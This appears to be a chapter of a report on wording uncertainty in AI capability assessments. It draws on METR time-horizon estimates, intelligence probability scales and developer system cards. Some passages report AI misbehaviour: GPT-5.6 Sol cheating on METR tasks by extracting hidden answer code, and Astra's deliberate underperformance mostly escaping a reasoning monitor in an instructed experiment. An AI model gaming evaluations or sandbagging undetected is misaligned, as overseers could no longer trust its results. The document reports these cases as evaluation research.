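*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more information from easy tests. When new models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer separate them, but the transcripts may still show which model worked more skilfully. The researchers had a language model compare transcripts of easy tasks that old and new models had both solved. They used these comparisons to predict how 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 would do on harder tasks. Their average squared error was 0.26, against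 1.37 for a simple baseline. This baseline is weak, however, because it gives every new model the average ability of the older ones and therefore assumes no progress.

The method did best in coding and cybersecurity, where its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. In mathematics and science, where the tests also covered early 2024, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods. The worst failure came in early 2025, when the method underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If those units work like log-odds, a task with a predicted success rate of 5% would have had an actual rate of 30% to 51%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge reduced the error by only about half.

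These methods seem most likely to underestimate a new model when developers have changed how they build models, which is also when an old inability claim is most likely to fail. An author who uses one of these methods should therefore check whether the successor has a new training method or architecture and, if it does, extend the range further upwards than past errors alone would suggest. The transcript method also requires somebody to run the successor on the easy tasks, so it can make a small bridge test more informative but cannot replace one.

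METR combined prediction and measurement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves beyond human control. METR then judged that the new model was such an increment, with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that mattered for those risks. It also measured the model's time horizon, which it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate, a little over 2 hours, is well inside that range, so the measurement supported METR's judgement but didn't show how much the model had improved.

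### What the intervals leave out

METR calculates time horizons with a formula much like the Rasch model, but uses the time a human needs for each task in place of the task's difficulty. It fits an S-shaped curve to an AI model's successes and failures, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored cheating.

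| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The cheating included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR trusted none of the three numbers, and each scoring rule has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task has shown neither that it can do the task honestly nor that it can't. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

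Both of the other estimates are above 40 hours, which a reader who saw only the standard result would probably take as a reasonable upper limit. METR calculates the interval after choosing a scoring rule, so the interval accounts for the limited number of tasks and runs but not for doubt about the rule itself.

The interval can also fail to account for a mistake in the analysis. On 3 March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting, where a mathematical penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their time horizons were too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the data and fitting the curve again, so each refit had included the same error.

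METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would matter for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon of about 12 hours was the longest at that point.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to about 35% shorter |
| Only the tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Allowing for errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% shorter, though anywhere from no change to 60% is possible |

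As a check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

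Most of METR's alternative estimates stayed inside the original interval, which was already very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Its intervals account for this, so adding tasks narrows them. In January, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and the intervals do not account for errors in those estimates.

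Anyone who cites a time horizon should therefore give the date they copied it. An author who took a recent model's figure from METR's website in February 2026 could have a number that METR reduced in March. METR keeps a dated list of changes on the page, where it also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

For X, the equivalent precaution is to report how the result would change under another defensible scoring rule. The specialist accepted both of Model B's successes, but if she had rejected one as cheating, the interval would have run from 0.3% to 45%. The author adds a statistical note to the file:

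Model A succeeded in 0 of 30 runs in March 2026 (one-sided 95% upper bound of 9.5%). Model B succeeded in 2 of 10 runs in December (exact 95% interval from 2.5% to 56%). Because the test conditions differed, the gap between these results does not measure the improvement between the models. All 40 runs used one task and one prompt, so neither range covers other prompts or similar tasks. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate for Model B is 25%. This estimate excludes the March runs because both of Model B's successes took more tokens than the March limit. Counting those runs in full would lower it to 7%. The figures do not cover models from other developers.

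## Stating likelihood and confidence for past and present separately

The December author can take ranges for two success rates from the statistical note, but a minister will want a few sentences in plain words. Readers often misunderstand words such as "likely" and "confident", even when the writer chose them carefully. American intelligence analysts discovered this in 1951 and have disagreed about how to fix it ever since.

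### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by US agencies for senior policymakers, described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA official who worked on these estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

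Kent made a chart that assigned percentages to five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He had started with eleven phrases but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Many colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it. Kent called his own side "mathematicians" and his opponents "poets", because his opponents thought a writer could convey only a general impression of the odds.

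He also warned that "could" expresses a possibility in some sentences and a capability in others. So "Model B could do X" may mean that Model B has the ability, or that it might turn out to have it. An author should write "is able to" for the ability and give odds for the possibility.

Kent also saw a problem with "unlikely" and its synonyms. "Unlikely" is correct by his chart for a 30% chance, but when the possibility is important, the word sounds far more dismissive than the writer intends. A 30% chance that a current model can help someone make a pathogen would justify urgent work, but few ministers would realize that if they read "unlikely".

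He distinguished three kinds of statement, using a briefing about an airfield. The length of the runway is a fact, known from aerial photographs. That the airfield is military is a judgement about something knowable, which the evidence makes about 90% likely. Whether the other country will lengthen the runway is a guess about a decision its leaders may not have made yet. The AI equivalents are Model A's thirty failures, Model B's ability before anyone has tested it, and the ability of a model not yet built. An author who covers all three in one sentence about "AI models" hides how much the evidence for them differs.

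### The American bands and the British yardstick

The US agencies eventually adopted a scale much like Kent's. In ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells analysts to use one of two sets of terms for likelihood.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
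| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages mixing terms from the two sets, since a reader might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things.

The bands are wide in the middle, so "unlikely" covers both a one-in-five chance and one only slightly worse than even. They are also crude at the bottom, which matters more for catastrophic risks. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012) that "less than five percent" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. A government might spend heavily to prevent a disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance and very little if the chance were one in a million.

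ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. Analysts should give the likelihood in one sentence, then their confidence and the reasons for it in another.

Analysts must also state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. An example is the assumption that Model B is no better at the task than Model A. Where appropriate, analysts should also name signs that would change the judgement.

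Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government says Defence Intelligence developed it in the early 2000s and analysts across government now use an updated form. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) presents it alongside a separate framework for confidence, the Analytical Confidence Ratings. In the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, the UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) also asks analysts to distinguish judgements that use available information from those that rely entirely on assumptions.

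Any such scale needs careful design to avoid gaps and overlaps. In *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami (2018) found that the Defence Intelligence version then in use had no term for 11% to 14% or for an even chance. An analyst who thought the odds were even had to overstate or understate them. The American bands have no gaps but share endpoints, so a chance of exactly 20% can be either "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

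### What "high confidence" leaves unclear

Unlike likelihood, which runs from 0 to 100%, confidence has no natural scale, and US agencies have never settled what its three levels mean. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints the definitions that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, began using around 2005.

| Level | What it generally means |
|---|---|
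| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and from credible sources, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence |
| Low | The information is questionable or fragmentary, or there are serious concerns about the sources |

A judgement can apparently earn high confidence because the evidence is good or because the question is easy, and the reader cannot tell which.

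Other agencies use the same three words with different criteria. A National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024 but based on information up to April 2019, reports that all of them emphasised the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". Senior officials complained that they could not understand sentences containing both a likelihood and a confidence level. Those complaints led to guidance in 2013 and then to the rule in ICD 203, but the confusion continued. The paper offers four options without choosing among them: better guidance, a rebuilt scale, a different method altogether, or no change.

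A real case suggests that a judgement can be stated as almost certain and still carry low confidence, although the paper says that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes no sense if the next sentence reports low confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) recounts how Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But analysts had found no other parts of such a programme, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike.

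The combination makes sense when the certainty comes from background knowledge rather than evidence about the particular case. If Model A had completed the task in March, for example, an author might be almost certain that Model B could too, without any direct evidence about Model B. The author should tell readers where the certainty comes from, since they can't learn that from a label such as "low confidence".

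### Iraq in 2002

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq became a notorious example of undefined confidence. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and in some areas expanding them. Readers could take this to mean either that the claim was perhaps 90% likely to be true, or that it was perhaps 60% likely and most analysts agreed it was probably true. There was little discussion at the time of which reading was right.

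The claim about nuclear weapons was in the present tense, but much of the support for it came from the past. Analysts interpreted circumstantial evidence in the light of Saddam Hussein's earlier behaviour. They did not make clear how much of their conclusion came from that history and how much from recent observations. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought their biggest mistake, worse than reaching the wrong conclusion, was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were. According to Marchio, an official commission found in 2005 that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgements or the assumptions behind them.

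The layout made the problem worse. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 42 paragraphs supporting the main conclusion at the start of the key judgements. The objection appeared in a two-paragraph box at the end of the section, and readers would have noticed both the objection and how little space it had.

In an AI assessment, "models remain unable to do X" and "models still cannot do X" sound like reports of recent tests. If the last test was in March, "remain" and "still" express an assumption that nothing important has changed since. The author should give the date of the test instead and defend the assumption separately.

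### Iran in 2007

The agencies were more careful five years later. Their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, as quoted by Friedman and Zeckhauser, made separate judgements about the past, the present and the future.

| Judgement about Iran | How the agencies qualified it | Comparable AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High confidence | Model A failed the task in March |
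| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate confidence | No model available in December can do the task |
| Iran would not enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013 | Success "unlikely" | No model released next year will be able to do it |

This layout suits evidence from earlier models. A reader who doubts the claim about the present can still rely on the one about the past, and after a new test the writer need only revise one line. The drop from high to moderate confidence also shows where the argument is weakest, which in an AI assessment is usually the inference from the old model to the new one.

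The agencies' vocabulary is a poorer guide. They used the word "confidence" 19 times in the key judgements to express how probable a statement was, although they had defined it in the estimate's introduction as the strength of the evidence. They never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgement. "Moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its programme therefore left readers unsure whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%.

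The published assessment called it "unlikely" that Iran would enrich enough uranium by 2013. That word was compatible with a 10% or a 40% chance, and with low or high confidence in either figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser write out all four combinations as statements the agencies could have made, each with a reason, such as speculation about Iran's technical potential or reliable information about it. The published wording covered both a well-supported 40% and a speculative 10%, although a government might respond quite differently to each.

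The Iranian case differs from the AI case in several ways. The Iranian judgements were about a single programme, and a halted programme stays halted until somebody decides to restart it, so an analyst without new evidence could reasonably expect the halt to continue. Model A and Model B are different systems, and the developer built Model B to improve on Model A. An AI assessor without new evidence should therefore expect a successor to do better.

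The claims about the past also differ. Analysts inferred from intelligence that Iran had halted its programme, so it was sensible to attach "high confidence" to that claim. Model A's thirty failures, however, are a matter of record. Writing "high confidence that Model A could not do the task" would imitate the wording about Iran but claim far more than the logs show.

The most useful difference is that an AI assessor can often test the model. American analysts had no direct access to Iran's leaders or its most important sites, but anyone with access to Model B can run the task on it, as the bridge test showed. When an assessor has only moderate confidence about a current model, the reason may be that nobody has run the test, in which case the report should say so.

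### Splitting confidence into three parts

Because "confidence" can refer to several things, Friedman and Zeckhauser later proposed dividing it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information is likely to change the estimate. These can vary independently. For example, climate scientists may run rigorous simulations and still disagree widely about the results. An estimate of the risk of war in ten years may rely almost entirely on speculation, but another month of study would hardly change it.

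The distinction affects what a decision maker should do. When the evidence is weak, waiting may be wise if a better answer will be ready in a week, but it achieves nothing if nobody can improve the evidence in time.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these differences. In 2016 they gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three short scenarios, including a raid to free hostages. They randomly varied the stated probability that the hostages were in the building (60% or 75%) and each of the three parts of confidence. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether to approve the raid, whether to gather more information first, and how hard the decision would be to justify ethically and publicly.

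Probability, disagreement among the analysts and the prospect of better information each had a statistically significant effect on support for action. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed significance (P = 0.06). When analysts expected that more work could change their estimate, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When analysts expected no change, disagreement raised the average preference for waiting from 4.31 to 5.01.

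In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each forecast on the three parts of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences followed consistent patterns across questions, which suggests that people were not answering at random.

These results show that people can tell the three parts apart and take them into account, but not that doing so improves their decisions. Short written scenarios also leave out most of the pressures a real minister faces. Still, the method requires only two or three extra sentences. The table applies it to the claim that Model B can do X, before and after the bridge test.

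| Part of confidence | 1 December, before the test | 10 December, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | No direct evidence about Model B | Ten complete logs, with both successes checked by a specialist |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Wide, since colleagues could defend very different odds | Narrow on whether Model B can do X, wide on how often |
| Likely effect of new information | Large, because one success would settle the question | Small on whether it can, large on how often |

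The most useful fact in the first column is that a cheap test could answer the question within days, and a single label such as "moderate" would hide it.

### How people understand words of probability

Kent's survey of his own board was informal, but later research supports his main point. In 1964, the CIA published Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey of terms used in intelligence reports. Wark found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

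Dhami describes a larger 2008 study by Wallsten and colleagues, in which 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they used for uncertainty. The analysts then used these phrases to describe the chance that a pointer would land on red on each of 101 spinners, which were part red and part black. They used 170 different phrases in total, and the most popular, "likely" and "unlikely", appeared on only about 70 of the lists. Individual analysts were fairly consistent in using their own phrases, so most of the confusion arises when one person reads another's words.

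An official scale reduces the number of phrases but does not ensure that people use them as intended. In 2015 Ho and colleagues asked 61 Canadian and British analysts how well various percentages matched the phrases in the American and British scales. The analysts put the phrases in roughly the right order but attached different numbers to them than the official ones. They also gave "very likely" and "almost certain" numerically indistinguishable meanings, though ICD 203 puts these in separate bands. In Dhami's spinner experiment, 26 British analysts again used a wide variety of language and used some phrases differently from the official scale.

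The subject can also change how people read a phrase such as "unlikely". Dhami cites research in which people's interpretations depended on whether a military operation was described as a potential success or failure, and on their attitudes to climate change. A minister who already fears AI may therefore read "unlikely" as a higher chance than a sceptical colleague would.

Most of the people in these studies were analysts, who write such phrases for a living. The spinners also had exact, known probabilities, which assessors of an untested model don't have. Ministers with no training in the official scale would probably agree even less on what the phrases mean, though these studies didn't test that. A glossary at the back of a report would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

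### Numbers and false precision

Analysts could instead state the probability as a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 expressed probability numerically, even counting phrases such as "close to even". They argue that an analyst has to estimate a probability to choose the right word from a scale, so the analyst may as well report it.

The usual objection to numbers is that they look more precise than the evidence allows. The UK government gives this reason for using words instead, noting that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. Canadian analysts interviewed for research that Dhami cites had the same worry. They also feared that managers would use the numbers to check how often the analysts were right, though for readers this check is one of the best reasons to have numbers.

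Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a rounded figure with a confidence statement does not claim much precision. "About a 40% chance, with low confidence because the evidence is speculative" is modest but clear. They suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, and more finely for very small ones. How readers react to precise numbers is less certain. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that researchers had rarely tested the claim that precise probabilities bias decision makers.

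Marchio recounts that in January 1976 analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried adding percentages for the probability that a judgement was correct and the letters A, B or C for confidence in the sources. The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and the 128 who replied may have been unusually interested. They mostly liked the percentages but showed little enthusiasm for the letters, so the agency kept only the percentages. A 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little demand for numerical scales. The DIA's use of percentages faded within a few years, after the officials who had pushed for it left. One analyst also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track whether its judgements had been right.

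The best compromise for an AI assessment is probably to print the word and its range together, as in "likely (55–80%)", every time the judgement matters. The author can give a single rounded figure if a calculation supports it. Kent advised authors who cannot defend even a wide range to write "possible", with no adjective and no odds. "Serious possibility" and "real possibility" suggest odds without committing the writer to any.

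### Confidence in an argument with several steps

Safety engineers use "confidence" differently. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for safety arguments. In this method, the author breaks a claim such as "this model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack" into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might be wrong. The author must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The author can also give each smaller claim a probability and combine these into a figure for the whole argument.

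The claim that current models cannot do X depends on four premises, about capability, elicitation, tools and the validity of the task. A cautious way to combine the uncertainty in these premises is to add up the doubts. If the author is 90% sure of each premise, the doubts add up to 40%, so the chance that all four hold is at least 60%. If the author is only 70% sure of each, the doubts add up to 120%, and the calculation gives no useful lower bound.

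The inputs are still judgements, so the total is no more objective than they are. An intelligence analyst would also call the total a likelihood, because it expresses how likely the claim is to be true. The December author benefits more from having to write down each doubt than from the total. An argument can look strong when each step seems fairly safe, even if the conclusion is only slightly more likely than not.

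### Wording the judgement on Model A and Model B

Suppose the author had to report on 1 December, before the bridge test. A hurried draft might read:

> We assess with high confidence that current AI models are unlikely to be able to do X, although future models could.

The high confidence comes from the March logs, but the sentence applies it to models that nobody has tested. The sentence also combines confidence with likelihood, so a reader may think success is almost impossible. "Unlikely" could mean anything from 20% to 45%, and "could" might refer to an ability or a possibility. The draft omits the date of the evidence, the reason for the confidence and what would change the conclusion.

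A sound version takes more space:

> Model A failed task X in all 30 runs between 9 and 12 March 2026, with medium reasoning, no web search and a limit of 500,000 tokens per run. Its developer has since replaced it with Model B, which nobody has tested on X. As of 1 December 2026, we estimate a 40% chance that Model B would succeed at least once in 30 runs with its content filter switched off. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on Model B's general scores and new tools rather than a test of X. Colleagues could reasonably give much higher or lower odds. Evaluators will run X on Model B ten times from 7 December, and one genuine success would show that a current model can do X.

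ICD 203 would allow the author to call a 40% chance "unlikely", which is a good reason to print the number.

After the bridge test, the paragraph about Model A stays the same apart from its last sentence, because nothing that happened in December changes the March record. The author rewrites the rest:

> Model B completed X in 2 of 10 runs between 7 and 9 December 2026, with high reasoning, web search and a limit of 5 million tokens per run. At least one current model can therefore do X. If evaluators ran Model B ten more times under the same conditions, it would very likely (80–95%) succeed at least once. We have moderate confidence in this estimate. A specialist confirmed both successes, but ten runs are too few to establish how often Model B succeeds, and more runs could raise or lower the estimate considerably. If further review found that Model B had cheated in both successful runs,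 we would withdraw the conclusion that a current model can do X. The evaluators had switched off Model B's content filter. We have not assessed whether members of the public could get round it, or whether success at X would enable someone to cause the harm.

The estimate behind "very likely" leaves out the March runs and gives an 88% chance of at least one success in ten. Counting each March run as a fifth of a run would lower the chance to 77%, or "likely", and counting them in full would lower it to 49%, a "roughly even chance". The author puts these two figures in the statistical note, beside the reason for leaving out the March runs, so that a reviewer can disagree with that choice.

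The statement "At least one current model is able to do X" needs no likelihood, because the specialist confirmed two successes. The confidence statement therefore applies only to the estimate of how Model B would do in further runs. A reader who thinks the author's odds are too high can still accept that Model B has done the task.

People will copy parts of the statement into briefings and slides without the rest. Kent's office had the same worry about tables of highly speculative figures on nuclear weapons, so it printed a red warning across them. The December author puts the dates and test conditions in the same sentences as the results, so anyone who copies a result is likely to copy the dates and conditions too.

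## How published AI assessments word their conclusions

Before submitting the report, the December author reads recent assessments from developers and public bodies, to cite them and to see how other writers handle aging evidence. For each assessment, the author asks which snapshot was tested and when, how good the source is, how likely the conclusion is to be true, how confident the writers are, and how far the conclusion applies beyond the tested model. Developers usually answer the questions about the snapshot and the source at least partly. They seldom give odds that a model has a dangerous ability. Instead they use phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "treat as", from which readers mostly learn what the company will do.

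### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity level, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August and September 2026, OpenAI described in four ways where GPT-6 Astra stood relative to this threshold.

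| Date | OpenAI's wording | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | The evidence does not exclude the level |
| August 18 | "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold | Some evidence points towards the level |
| September 1 | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | Astra is probably or certainly at the level |
| September 3 | Astra "reaches the Critical level" | Astra is at the level |

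OpenAI published the first version in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one day after reaching the conclusion. OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and the views of experts. Like Kent's bare "possible", "cannot rule out" gives no odds. It would have been accurate whether the chance that Astra was Critical was 10% or 90%.

The phrase did commit OpenAI to action. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing. Readers could therefore learn much more from the August sentence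 about OpenAI's obligations than about Astra's abilities.

By August 18, OpenAI was reporting preliminary evidence of the capability in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It explained the firmer wording of September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

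OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. The browser attack first worked after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the released product's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Reporting the problem with the first test is good practice because readers can see that the final result came from the released product.

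There is still a gap between the public evidence and the first condition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system, and does not explain how many would count as many. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own results are good evidence that Astra can break into some hardened systems by itself. Calling it Critical took a further judgement, so "we believe" is a better guide to the evidence than the flat "reaches" in the system card's summary. (OpenAI kept "we believe" in the card's detailed section on cybersecurity.)

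The August statement identifies the model only as "Astra", and OpenAI continued some development of the model before the September release. The change in wording may therefore reflect a better model as well as better evidence. According to the system card, its scores for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. An author who compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore take both figures from the same card.

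The September rating applies only to Astra. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and rated it Critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated only High. By mid-November OpenAI had also published a card for the GPT-6.2 models, so the December author would be wrong to present the Astra card as a description of OpenAI's current models.

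### High in biology, as a precaution

In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures this capability with four tests of laboratory knowledge, and bases the indicative threshold for each test on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
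|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, or two if refusals count as failures. OpenAI reports both sets of scores and uses the higher ones because Astra refused many of the questions. OpenAI also warns that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models.

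"Precautionarily" is a fair word for this evidence, because the tests suggest that Astra could help a novice but nobody has shown that it does so in a laboratory. OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion, so readers know what evidence to look for. In the meantime, the wording commits OpenAI to its High safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and limiting some biological help to vetted organisations.

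OpenAI was firmer about the Critical level in biology, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". On a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 and did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. These results support the conclusion, but OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says three of them were difficult to set. The conclusion does not mention that the thresholds may change.

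The same card also gives a reason to be careful with Astra's low scores. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the biology tests, but it does weaken every conclusion that relies on Astra doing badly, including OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement.

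The most careful statement of scope in the card comes from AISI. Its tests showed that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI added that it had not directly tested whether Astra successfully evades monitors, had been unable to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and was making no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two biological thresholds

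Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 (help with known weapons) but not CB-2 (help with novel ones). The CB-1 conclusion can rely almost entirely on evidence from earlier models, since Anthropic had already treated Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July as having CB-1 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the new tests, which give no sign that it had lost the ability. Like OpenAI's "precautionarily", "treat as" commits the company to safeguards, here the expanded biological protections it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

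The conclusion about CB-2 is that the model lacks a capability, and this needs more evidence. A developer can sometimes safely carry over such a conclusion from an earlier model, because the new model is weaker than one already found to be below the threshold. In May, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model. Anthropic similarly argued that Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test.

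That argument doesn't work for Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Mythos 5.1 may also be only slightly below the CB-2 threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding that the model was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On September 1 Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and three weeks later used it as the main comparison for Opus 5.5. If a model is already close to a threshold, a successor that differs "only modestly" might cross it.

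Anthropic's case is stronger than a bare claim of similarity because it includes new evidence that Opus 5.5 shares several of Mythos 5.1's disqualifying weaknesses. The view that these weaknesses are serious enough to stop a model from replacing scarce human experts is carried over from the earlier assessment. The word "several" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the other weaknesses.

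The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the update among the changes to the company's policy. "Below CB-2" may therefore mean something slightly different in September than it did in June. An author who compares the verdicts to show a trend should first check that the definition stayed the same.

Outsiders have started to examine the evidence behind these conclusions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* looks at the public case for Mythos 5.1 and notes that the case depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the most recent automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. Developers cannot easily repeat labor-intensive evaluations every few weeks, which may be one reason Anthropic relies on comparisons between models.

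Other conclusions in the Opus 5.5 card vary in how easy they are to disprove. On AI research, Anthropic reports that its measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. A later measurement could contradict that. On cyber, it writes, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This describes only what Anthropic saw, so its value depends on whether the tests were hard enough to reveal the ability. The card's summary rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low" and refers readers to the August *Risk Report*, which came out before Opus 5.5.

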